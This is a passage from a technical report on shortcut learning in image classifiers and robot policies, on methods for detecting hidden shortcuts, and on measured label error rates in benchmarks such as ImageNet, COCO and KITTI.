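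A comparison within LAION is more convincing because it held the amount of data constant. The researchers took three subsets of 6.4 million images in which the strength of the link between a picture's topic and its camera settings was 0.396, 0.255 and 0.166. The encoder trained on the subset with the weakest link generally showed the least interference from camera traces and was also the best at recognising what the pictures showed.

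Pretraining on varied robot tasks can also reduce reliance on shortcuts. In Gerigk and colleagues' background test, SmolVLA never followed the swapped cue, but the same model without pretraining on robot actions always did. The size and general ability of the underlying vision-language model were poor predictors of whether a model would follow the cue. The variant with the best average score on general benchmarks often followed it in the camera-angle test.

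The camera-angle test came from *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, a 2025 study by Xing, Luo and colleagues. According to Gerigk and colleagues' summary, robot data sets are fragmented and have too little diversity, so a task can become tied to a particular scene, camera position or robot. More data help only if they add variation that breaks these ties. A few dozen demonstrations with the cameras exchanged might do this, but another thousand with the same camera would not.

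The hospital data fit this account. The model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai data had the highest AUC in Indiana, at 0.815, compared with 0.725 for NIH alone and 0.756 for Mount Sinai alone. Adding a hospital may have helped on new patients even though it introduced a shortcut, but with so few cases in Indiana, the differences could be due to chance.

### From research models to products

None of these experiments tested a commercial product in use. The X-ray studies mostly used networks that researchers had built or rebuilt from published designs. Zech and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a model in an emergency department that misses a pneumothorax because the patient has no drain. The driving results come from simulators and recordings, and the robots of Gerigk and colleagues had to choose between only two tasks. The failure rates are therefore weak evidence of how often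 products fail.

Shortcut rates are probably lower in products. Several experiments used cues that always matched the right answer, whereas the natural link between class and compression in ImageNet is weak. When cup colour was the only cue, SmolVLA never followed it on the real robot. A company may also have more varied data, more sensors and the chance to test at several sites.

The chest drains and hospital differences came from ordinary medical practice and were not planted, so a product trained on routine hospital records would encounter similar patterns. Testing at new hospitals might not expose a model's reliance on them, because doctors elsewhere also treat collapsed lungs with drains and use portable scanners for patients too ill to move. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient positioning, one of the cues their models used, differed between positive and negative images in both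 of their data sets. A model that relies on such a cue can therefore keep some of its accuracy at a new hospital.

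## How hidden shortcuts are searched for

People found some of the shortcuts in hospital data by looking through images or errors by hand. More systematic methods differ mainly in how much the tester must already suspect. Some require the tester to name a cue, while others need only a second data set or the model itself.

### Changing one cue

In an intervention test, the tester takes some labelled images, changes a suspected cue in each one without changing the object, and compares the model's outputs before and after. For the pedestrian classifier, the tester could paste crossing stripes beneath bins and posts on the open road and count how many the classifier now labels as pedestrians.

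In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) turn this count into a score. They take images that lack the cue and that the model does not assign to the class linked with the cue. The score is the share of these images that the model assigns to that class once the cue is added. They treat a model as relying on a cue if the score is above 0.85, and as clean if it is below 0.1 for every class and cue they tested.

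The edit itself can mislead. Cutting out an object and pasting it elsewhere leaves seams and mismatched lighting, which can cause errors even if the model ignores backgrounds. *Noise or Signal* (2020) controls for this by comparing two kinds of edited picture from ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. In the Mixed-Same pictures, each object has a background from its own class. In the Mixed-Rand pictures, the background is random. The measure of reliance is

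background gap = (accuracy on Mixed-Same) − (accuracy on Mixed-Rand).

Suppose a model scores 95% on the original pictures, 89% on Mixed-Same and 77% on Mixed-Rand. The gap is 12 points, the difference between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. Comparing Mixed-Rand with the original pictures would give 18 points, but that includes 6 points lost even when the new background suits the object. The control works only if both edits do similar damage to the pictures. A duck cut from one lake may blend into another lake better than into a forest, which would make the seams more visible in Mixed-Rand.

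A test can also miss a cue that matters. In Alavi's voting model, where the cues are a car, its background and a nearby object, reversing either the background or the object alone does not change the predicted class. A tester who looked only at the predicted class would conclude that neither cue matters, even though reversing both together makes the prediction wrong. Comparing the model's scores as well as its predicted classes would reveal the effect of each cue. Testers can also change cues in pairs, but ten suspected cues already make 45 pairs.

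### Edits by generative models

A tester who has no cue in mind can use software to generate the edits. The software changes a picture in small steps until the classifier's output changes, and the tester looks at what is different in the picture. Researchers call the edited picture a counterfactual.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, show how counterfactuals can expose a shortcut. They trained a classifier to recognise smiling faces in photographs where a bolder watermark usually went with a smile. In one counterfactual, the software gave the person a smile. In another, it left the mouth unchanged and made the watermark bolder, which showed that the classifier was using the watermark.

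The smallest change that flips a network's answer is often a faint noise pattern that means nothing to a person. The software that Delzer and Bender used therefore passes its edits through a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to keep the pictures realistic. It also tries to change only one feature at a time, and when it makes several edits of the same picture, it blocks the features it has already changed.

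This method can find only cues that the generator can reproduce and a person can see. For example, the tester might not notice a change in the traces a camera leaves in an image. The generator may also have learned the same misleading link as the classifier, since Delzer and Bender trained both on the same skewed data. If that data included few people without stripes, the generator may struggle to remove the stripes without changing the person.

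### Data from another source

Testing on images from another hospital, camera or city can also reveal a shortcut that nobody has named. The tester needs labelled images from the new source to measure the difference in accuracy. For example, the pedestrian classifier would find 84.5% of pedestrians instead of 96.1% in an area where half of them were on the open road. But if place and label are linked as strongly in the new city as in the original data, the classifier would still find 96.1% and the test would miss the shortcut.

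Data from a new source can break a link between a feature and a label, depending on where the link came from. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of a collection in which only the waterbird pictures have a photographer's signature. Another photographer's pictures would probably break that link, but many of the waterbirds would still be on water.

A fall in accuracy can have causes other than a shortcut, such as thicker fog, a worse camera or different labelling rules. A comparison model trained on balanced data can help distinguish between the possible causes, as in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, but the tester has to know which attribute to balance.

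### Attribution maps and clustering

An attribution map gives each pixel a score for its contribution to the model's output. One way to make such a map is layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output and works backwards through the network. Each artificial neuron shares out its score among its inputs:

score passed to input i = (contribution of input i ÷ sum of all contributions) × score of the neuron.

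If a neuron has a score of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive scores of 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the model's output. In the smile classifier, the maps often highlighted the watermark, sometimes with little weight on the mouth.

A tester who inspects a few maps may happen to choose images without the cue. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, to examine a whole data set at once. It works as follows:

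1. The software makes an attribution map for every image.
2. It measures how similar the maps are. For maps hᵢ and hⱼ, a common measure is exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² ÷ 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
3. It places similar maps close together in a smaller space and groups them into clusters.
4. A person looks at each cluster and decides whether the model is using a sensible feature.

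Delzer and Bender illustrate this with handwritten digits, colouring half the zeros red and leaving all other digits white. The maps formed two clusters, one where the model used colour and one where it used shape. SpRAy suits cues like this, which affect only some images and produce a distinctive map. It is less suited to cues that overlap the object or cover the whole image, though maps from deeper network layers can sometimes separate such cues.

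### Explanations and unsuspected shortcuts

Researchers often test explanation methods on shortcuts they already know about. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether the methods also work when the tester does not know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees (to grade arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each data set they linked one class to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then used the score described above to compare models that relied on the planted cue with clean models.

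They tested three kinds of explanation. The first was attribution maps, made with four different methods. The second, concept activation, measures how sensitive the model's prediction of a class is to a concept that the tester defines with example images. The third ranks the training images by their influence on a particular prediction.

For attribution maps, the researchers used a similarity index on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the results for the hospital tag in hand X-rays. The "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

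| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relying model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Relying and clean models, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps can highlight a visible cue when the tester supplies images that contain it. The second row shows a risk of false alarms, because the maps also highlighted the tag in models that did not use it. A highlighted tag therefore justifies an intervention test but does not prove that the model uses a shortcut. None of the four mapping methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

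The third row represents a tester who does not know about the tag and looks only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the problem. The high similarity for guided backpropagation supports this, but the other three figures are low, so those maps did differ between models that rely on the tag and clean models. However, separately trained models may produce different maps anyway, and a tester with only one model has no clean version to compare it with.

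Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but it missed the blur. When they tested only ordinary clinical concepts, such as the wrist, they could not distinguish models that relied on a shortcut from models that did not. Ranking training images also depended on someone choosing a test image that contained the cue.

In the second part of the study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group of participants about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median ratings.

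| What participants saw | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Relying model, no warning | Relying model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Unwarned participants did not clearly reject the defective model, whichever explanation they saw. Among warned participants, only those who saw concept scores rejected it. The explanations may still have had some effect, as unwarned participants who saw them gave the defective model a 3 instead of a 4. But a one-point difference is weak evidence, because warned participants who saw only predictions rated the defective model higher than the clean one.

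Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that the similarity measures in this study are hard to interpret. In an artificial test, they compared pure noise with idealised maps that, on most kinds of image, differed clearly between models that relied on the cue and clean models. On images without the cue, the similarity between the two models' maps was 0.991 for the idealised maps and 0.996 for the noise, so the measure barely distinguished idealised maps from noise.

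One proposal replaces the human tester with a second classifier that sees an explanation and predicts whether the model behind it relies on a shortcut. The test used 100 models that relied on each planted cue and 100 that did not. The second classifier was trained on explanations from 70 models in each group and tested on explanations from the other 30. On pictures of simple shapes, it was right 72% to 83% of the time when given attribution maps and 80% to 89% of the time when given influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. On pictures that had no planted cue and came from classes not linked with it, the classifier was still right 59% to 69% of the time with attribution maps and 71% to 86% with influential training images.

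Explanations can therefore contain evidence of a shortcut that people usually overlook. But the researchers trained the second classifier separately for each cue, using 140 models whose status they knew. A developer with a single model and an unknown shortcut lacks such examples. The result supports the claim that a more useful detector is possible more strongly than the claim that one already exists.

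### Groups of failures

Slice discovery software searches for groups of similar examples on which a model has a high error rate. It uses a labelled test set, the model's errors and often the model's internal features. If the pedestrian classifier misses 30% of the people on the open road, and the network computes similar features for their crops, the software may find the group without using the place tags.

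Slice discovery, which looks for groups of examples with high error rates, can reveal a shortcut only if the test data contain exceptions to it. If every pedestrian in the test set were at a crossing, the search could not reveal that the model misses people on the open road. A group may also have a high error rate because its images are difficult or its labels are wrong. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) write in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* that slice discovery identifies which examples are at risk but is not designed to show which cue the model uses or where that cue appears.

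Their own method locates the cue, but the tester must already suspect an attribute, such as place. It compares attribution maps from three models: the one under test, a reference model trained for the same task on data roughly balanced by that attribute, and a model trained to recognise the attribute itself. The software divides each map into a grid and ranks the squares by their average score. It then uses the reference model's ranks to predict the ranks of the other two, and measures how closely the two sets of prediction errors agree:

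shortcut score = correlation(tested model's errors, attribute model's errors).

Suppose the pedestrian classifier and a model that recognises crossings both put more weight on the bottom of a crop than the reference model's map predicts. The shortcut score rises, and the bottom squares contribute most to it. A square can also contribute if both models put less weight on it than predicted, so a high contribution does not always mean that the tested model relies on that area. A similar calculation measures the tested model's agreement with the reference model after accounting for the attribute model.

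The software then groups images with similar patterns. Earlier work averaged over the whole data set, which could hide a shortcut that appears in different places in different images. Achara and colleagues tested five data sets, including Waterbirds and chest X-rays, and found several patterns within the same data set, with different error rates. A tester could start with the group that has the most errors.

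### Concept circuits

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for shortcuts inside vision transformers, a common type of image network. They train a second network to imitate part of the transformer using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A person can interpret each feature by looking at the images that activate it most. The learned weights show how strongly one feature tends to influence another, and the researchers call this set of links a concept circuit.

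To search for a shortcut, the software first finds the feature that most strongly supports a class. It then looks for other features that have a large weight on that feature but are seldom active in images of the class. It found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Earlier work had reported both links, so the examples show that the method can recover known shortcuts. Chen and colleagues do not report a detection rate or false-alarm rate.

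The rule could misclassify the stripes in the pedestrian data as a legitimate cause, because it treats a feature as legitimate if it has a large weight and is often active with the class, and stripes appear with 90% of the pedestrians. The method depends on having pictures of the class from a less biased source, so Chen and colleagues combined pictures from three data sets. This would not remove a link that exists in all three.

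There is better evidence that the weights reflect how a network works. In one network, disabling the ten most influential features for each of 50 classes reduced average accuracy from 60% to 22%, while disabling random features did not reduce it. In a separate test on Waterbirds, disabling features specific to land or water backgrounds raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 48% to 71%. But that test used images already sorted by background. The method also captures only part of how a transformer works, and a person still has to interpret the features.

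### The 2026 reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender tested whether methods for finding and fixing shortcuts still work when data are scarce. They used five data sets: coloured squares; smiling faces with watermarks; blond hair, with gender as the cue; tissue with or without breast cancer metastases, from two hospitals whose slides were tinted differently; and ovarian follicles, whose size was a misleading guide to their stage of growth. They made two versions of each of the first four, which with the follicle set gave nine test cases. Each of the eight versions had only 800 training and 200 validation images, including eight training and two validation images for each rare combination of class and cue.

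They compared last-layer retraining and group DRO with three methods based on explanations:

- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the cue, and removes it.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for being sensitive to that direction.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, makes counterfactuals and has a judge decide whether the object itself really changed class. If only the cue changed, the picture joins the training data with its original label.

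The table averages their results over the nine cases. Average group accuracy gives equal weight to each combination of class and cue.

| Method | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | What it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% | – |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% | Class and cue labels |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | Class and cue labels |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | Class and cue labels |
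| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | Class and cue labels |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% | An image generator and a judge |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine cases. But on one version of the tissue data, it left average group accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The judge was a model trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so a comparison by another team would be more convincing. Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because, in eight cases, it had only 32 images, all from the original training data, although its developers recommend using separate images.

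All the methods except CFKD need labels showing which images contain the cue. To see what happens when developers lack these labels, Delzer and Bender generated them with SpRAy. It gave usable labels in only five of the nine cases. In those five, using SpRAy's labels instead of the true ones lowered average group accuracy by about one to four points, depending on the method.

SpRAy worked very well on the coloured squares, where the cue was the brightness of the background. In one version of the smiling faces, it put 30 images into a group that should have had ten, and only six of the 30 belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers usually had to mark the clusters by hand. They already knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could get the same results.

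SpRAy also picked out cues that the researchers had not intended. It grouped the tissue images by a black bar that happened to occur in only one class, and the blond-hair images by background colour. These groups were no use for correcting the intended shortcut, but they would have been worthwhile leads for a tester looking for unsuspected shortcuts.

### What a clean search proves

A search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a shortcut by an amount that depends on how often the method finds shortcuts that exist. Let p be the probability of a shortcut before the search and d the detection rate. If the method never raises a false alarm, then

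probability of a shortcut after a clean search = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a shortcut, and the search finds 60% of shortcuts. Among 100 such models, 50 have a shortcut, and the search misses 20 of them. Those 20 pass, along with the 50 that have no shortcut, so a model that passes has a 20 in 70 chance of having a shortcut, or about 29%. The table shows how this probability changes under other assumptions.

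| Probability before the search | 30% detection | 60% detection | 90% detection | 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 9% | 5% |
| 80% | 74% | 62% | 29% | 17% |

The starting probability matters as much as the method. Developers who know that place predicts the label for 90% of their crops should probably start well above 50%. False alarms slightly weaken a clean result, because fewer clean models pass. If the method wrongly flags a fifth of clean models, the 29% rises to 33% (0.2 ÷ 0.6).

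A second search helps if it uses a method that finds shortcuts the first one missed. If each method detects 60% of shortcuts and their misses are unrelated, two clean results reduce the probability of a shortcut from 50% to 14%. If both methods miss the same shortcuts, the probability stays at 29%, the level after the first clean result. Similar methods are likely to miss some of the same shortcuts. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, attribution maps and concept activation both had trouble with the blurred background.

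### Planting known shortcuts

Developers can estimate the detection rate by planting shortcuts and counting how many their testers find. They add a cue to the training images of one class, train a model, and use an intervention test to confirm that the model relies on the cue. They then give the model to testers who do not know what the cue is, or whether there is one. They can also include some models without a planted cue to estimate the false-alarm rate.

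Small trials give imprecise estimates of how often testers find shortcuts. If testers find 12 of 20 planted shortcuts, the estimated detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. If the probability that a shortcut exists starts at 50%, a search that finds nothing would lower it to somewhere between 16% and 39%, even if real shortcuts were as easy to find as planted ones.

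Real shortcuts may well be harder to find than planted ones. Developers can plant only cues they have thought of, and they tend to choose cues that are easy to add and check, such as tags and stripes. Suppose testers find 70% of visible, well-defined cues but only 20% of diffuse ones such as blur. If 80% of the planted cues are visible, testers find 60% of them overall (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2). If only 30% of real shortcuts are visible, testers find 35% of those. The probability that a shortcut is present after a search finds nothing is then 39%, instead of the 29% calculated from the rate for planted cues.

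Results from Delzer and Bender suggest that a method can be much better at finding one shortcut than another. Delzer and Bender linked background brightness and gender to the class in the same proportions, with the same number of training images. SpRAy separated the images by brightness almost perfectly but could not produce usable labels for gender. A developer who had tested SpRAy only on planted brightness cues would have greatly overestimated it.

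Planting a shortcut also requires training a new model, which may differ from the one the developers want to use. A strong planted cue could displace a weaker shortcut that the original model relies on. Testers who know they are in a trial may also search harder than they would in an ordinary review.

Developers can reduce some of these problems by planting several kinds of cue at different strengths and reporting a detection rate for each. Poor results are easier to interpret than good ones. For example, testers who miss a tag in the corner of an X-ray will probably also miss a faint colour cast, but finding every tag is only weak evidence that they would notice the cast.

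## How many labels in benchmark datasets are wrong

The argument from coverage to safety also assumes that the labels in each cell are correct. This is a separate weakness from shortcut learning, which can happen even when every label is correct. Researchers have checked labels mainly in public benchmarks, the shared data sets they use to compare models. They report error rates from 0.15% to more than 40%, and much of that range comes from differences in what they count as an error.

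### Kinds of label error

In image classification, each picture has one label, and the usual error is a wrong class, such as a signpost labelled "pedestrian". In object detection, every object needs a class and a box, so labellers can also miss an object or draw its box in the wrong place. A missed object can later cause a wrong class label. If developers crop the pictures and label every crop without a recorded person "other", a crop that shows a missed pedestrian will be mislabelled.

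Researchers measure how well two boxes agree by their intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area where the boxes overlap ÷ total area the two boxes cover.

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. The same placement error lowers IoU more for a small object. If a labeller draws a box four pixels too far to the left, its IoU with the correct box is 0.82 for a nearby person whose box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, but 0.43 for a distant person whose box is 10 by 25. The second value is below the common minimum of 0.5.

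Some cases have no clear correct label. A dark shape in fog may be a person or a post, and careful labellers may disagree about it. Whether a label for such a case counts as an error depends on how much agreement the researchers require.

Wrong condition tags, such as "fog" on a clear picture, put examples in the wrong cells and affect rare conditions most. Suppose a collection has 10,000 crops in clear weather and 200 in fog, and the tagging software tags all the foggy crops correctly but also tags 2% of the clear ones as foggy. The fog cells then hold 400 crops, half of which show clear weather. The studies below measure errors in classes, objects and boxes, but not in condition tags.

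### Ten test sets

The first broad measurement came from Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They studied six collections of images, three of text and one of sound. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used a method called confident learning to pick out suspicious examples for people to review. It works as follows:

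1. A model gives each example a probability for every class. The model must not have trained on that example's label.
2. For each class j, the software calculates a threshold tⱼ, the average probability of class j among the examples labelled j.
3. If an example labelled i has a probability of at least tⱼ for class j, the software counts it as probably belonging to j. If several classes qualify, it chooses the most probable one.
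4. From these counts, the software estimates the share of wrong labels, ρ.
5. It ranks the n examples by (probability of the given label) − (highest probability of any other class), and flags the lowest ρ × n.

Suppose the crops labelled "other" get an average probability of 0.80 for that class. A crop labelled "pedestrian" with a probability of 0.85 for "other" would then count as a likely error in step 3, but one with 0.70 would not. A separate threshold for each class helps because a model may give consistently lower probabilities for some classes than for others.

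The method assumes that the chance of each kind of mistake depends only on the true class. This assumption fits road scenes poorly, because labellers are probably more likely to mislabel a person in fog than the same person in daylight. The software can also miss errors because of the model it uses. If the model relied on crossing stripes to recognise pedestrians, the software would probably not flag a bin at a crossing that someone had labelled "pedestrian".

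Five paid workers then reviewed each flagged example. They saw typical examples of the given class and of the class the model predicted, and chose the given label, the predicted label, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong unless at least three of the five chose it. For the two largest collections, QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, the workers checked only a random sample of the flagged examples.

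| Data set | Contents | Flagged | Confirmed, of those checked | Estimated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 93 | 88% | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs, 256 classes | 2,360 | 19% | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
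| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 533,249 | 73% | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | Doodles | 6,825,383 | 75% | 10.12% |

The average label error rate is 3.3%, with each dataset weighted equally, but this is a poor estimate of the rate in any one dataset. The way people made the labels explains some of the variation. MNIST's digits come from forms that told people which digits to write. QuickDraw's doodles come from a game that asked players to draw a given word, and some drawings are unfinished or show something else.

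These figures are lower bounds because the workers reviewed only the examples that the software flagged. To see what the software had missed, Northcutt and colleagues had experts review 1,934 ImageNet pictures, spending an average of 67 seconds on each instead of the workers' five. The experts found errors in 41.4% of the flagged pictures and 16.0% of the others. Since the software had left 89% of ImageNet unflagged, the researchers raised their estimate of its error rate from about 6% to nearly 20%.

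About half of that higher figure comes from pictures in which the experts saw both the given class and another one. A photograph of a dog on a sofa might be labelled "sofa", which is true but incomplete. Combining the experts' results for flagged and unflagged pictures suggests that the given label was simply wrong for about 9% of ImageNet. A defensible error rate for ImageNet could therefore be 6%, 9% or 20%, depending on how hard the reviewers look and whether they count an incomplete label as an error.

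### Larger models and wrong labels

Northcutt and colleagues also compared 34 image networks on ImageNet. Removing the wrong labels hardly changed the ranking on the whole test set. But on the 1,428 pictures for which at least three workers had agreed on a different label, the networks that most often matched the original, wrong labels tended to do worse on the corrected ones. In the table, PyTorch and Keras are software libraries that supply their own trained versions of the same networks.

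| Network | Matched the wrong label | Matched the corrected label |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large (Keras) | 19.6% (1st of 34) | 66.3% (29th) |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14.9% (9th) | 66.8% (28th) |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 13.5% (20th) | 73.7% (2nd) |
| AlexNet (PyTorch) | 11.1% (31st) | 59.0% (34th) |
| ResNet-18 (PyTorch) | 6.5% (34th) | 82.4% (1st) |

All the networks had trained on other pictures, so they could not have memorised these wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn the labellers' habitual mistakes, or that researchers have tuned newer designs to do well on this benchmark. If labellers regularly marked people on scooters as "other", a large classifier might learn to do the same, which would raise its test score.

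However, size doesn't fully explain the rankings. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design but rank 2nd and 28th on the corrected labels. AlexNet, an old and fairly simple network, comes last. The researchers also used a ResNet-50 to select the pictures, which may favour networks that make similar predictions.

"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" simulates noisier test data by randomly removing correctly labelled pictures, which raises the share of mislabelled ones. It reports that when this share rises from 2.9% to about 9%, ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, although ResNet-50 still looks better on the original labels.

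The reported crossing point of 9% is hard to reconcile with the table. ResNet-18 leads the PyTorch version of ResNet-50 by 8.7 points on the mislabelled pictures, so the two would tie with 9% of pictures mislabelled only if ResNet-50 led by about 0.9 points on the rest. But the usual ImageNet accuracies of these networks are about 70% and 76%, and a six-point gap would put the crossing point at about 40%. The evidence that some networks reproduce labelling mistakes is therefore stronger than the evidence that a slightly noisier test set would make developers choose the wrong network.

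### Labelling four detection data sets again

Confident learning flags existing labels that may be wrong, so it is of little use for finding a person nobody labelled. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) paid for 5,000 hours of work to relabel four detection datasets: COCO and Pascal VOC, which contain everyday scenes, and KITTI and Cityscapes, which contain street scenes.

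For each picture and class, three annotators in turn put a dot on every object they could find, even if they were unsure. Each could see the earlier dots and add missing ones. Two annotators then drew or corrected a box around each marked object, and at least 11 annotators chose a class for the contents of the box. Their votes form a soft label, such as 80% "pedestrian" and 20% "cyclist". Some objects went through further rounds, up to a total of 44 votes. Experts also removed duplicate boxes.

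The annotators did all this only for the Cityscapes validation images. On the training images, they kept the original boxes and added missing objects.

The annotators also saw a suggested class, which can influence their votes. In a check on kitchen objects in COCO, the suggested class received 90% of the votes on average, compared with 73% when annotators saw no suggestion. KITTI had no such bias. Penquitt and colleagues adjusted the soft labels to reduce this effect.

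Experts counted the visible objects in 600 images from each dataset, or in all 500 validation images for Cityscapes, to find out how many objects each set of labels missed. Penquitt and colleagues also reviewed the original boxes that had no counterpart among the new ones and restored those that showed real objects.

| Data set | Missed by original labels | Missed by new labels | Missed after putting back original boxes |
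|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% | 3.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% | 7.2% |
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% | 10.6% |

The new labels are clearly more complete than the originals, but they still miss one object in ten on KITTI. In a random sample of 200 original labels from each data set, an expert found between one and six that certainly gave the wrong class for the object in the box, and the error rates for the new labels were similar or slightly higher.

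### Lenient and strict counts

Penquitt and colleagues also compared the two sets of labels box by box. They called an object missing if its new box had an IoU of at most 0.1 with every original box, and misplaced if its highest IoU was between 0.1 and 0.5. They counted class errors only where the two boxes had an IoU above 0.7. The lenient count includes objects of any size whose class received at least half of the votes. The strict count includes only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class received at least 80% of the votes.

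The table gives errors as a percentage of the original labels. The last row adds up the counts for the training and validation images and leaves out some regions of KITTI.

| Data set | Missing, lenient | Misplaced, lenient | Wrong class, lenient | Missing, strict | Misplaced, strict | Wrong class, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| COCO | 44.1% | 21.0% | 0.7% | 7.3% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
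| Pascal VOC | 11.6% | 7.0% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| KITTI, whole picture | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| KITTI, outside "don't care" regions | 16.8% | 16.9% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 5.3% | 1.2% |

Penquitt and colleagues conclude that missing objects are the main source of error in all four data sets. That holds for the lenient count of whole pictures, but under the strict count, misplaced boxes outnumber missing objects in every data set except Cityscapes.

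KITTI's makers deliberately left some objects unlabelled and marked the areas containing them as "don't care" regions. About 71% of the missing objects in the lenient count are in these regions. Leaving them out was a decision about what the benchmark should test, so calling them label errors is misleading. The 41.5% miss rate includes these regions, so it does not show that KITTI's labellers were almost four times as careless as those of Cityscapes.

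Other data sets have milder versions of this problem. COCO sometimes has one box around a crowd, and Cityscapes has group labels for people and bicycles. Penquitt and colleagues counted the individuals in such groups separately, so some of the objects they counted as missing are people whom the original labellers had recorded as part of a group.

A test that ignores unlabelled regions does not measure whether a detector would find a pedestrian in one of them. A developer who makes a coverage claim should therefore restrict it to the labelled regions or label the rest.

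### The same detectors with new labels

Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors against both the original and the new labels, counting only new labels with at least 80% agreement. They used average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the labelled objects, draws accurate boxes and raises few false alarms. Each entry below gives the score on the original labels, then the score on the new ones.

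| Data set | YOLOv8-L | Faster R-CNN | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 51.7 → 47.8 | 47.1 → 43.1 | 56.9 → 52.1 |
| Pascal VOC | 74.4 → 67.4 | 61.2 → 55.6 | 80.0 → 73.8 |
| KITTI | 74.7 → 26.7 | 65.3 → 26.7 | 29.2 → 39.4 |
| Cityscapes | 38.1 → 44.4 | 35.9 → 41.0 | 34.2 → 43.8 |

YOLOv8-L's score on KITTI falls by almost two thirds when only the labels change. It had trained on the original labels, in which many distant objects did not count. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a written description and had not trained on KITTI's labels, scores higher with the new labels. Some of its apparent false alarms were probably real objects that the original labels had left out.

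Small objects do not fully explain the fall. YOLOv8-L's score drops from 67.5 to 12.9 on small objects, but it also drops from 77.5 to 41.9 on large ones. Differences in how the two teams drew boxes or defined classes may contribute. Rare classes could also have a large effect, because the overall score gives each class equal weight. For example, the number of sitting people in the KITTI validation images rose from 40 to 229.

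On Cityscapes, YOLOv8-L's score rises from 38.1 to 44.4 for two reasons. The new labels add missing objects, so some false alarms become correct detections, and the 80% agreement rule removes objects that people found hard to identify. Requiring only 50% agreement gives a score of 40.6, so more than half of the rise comes from the stricter rule. A score can therefore rise because the labels are more complete or because someone has removed the hard cases, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone.

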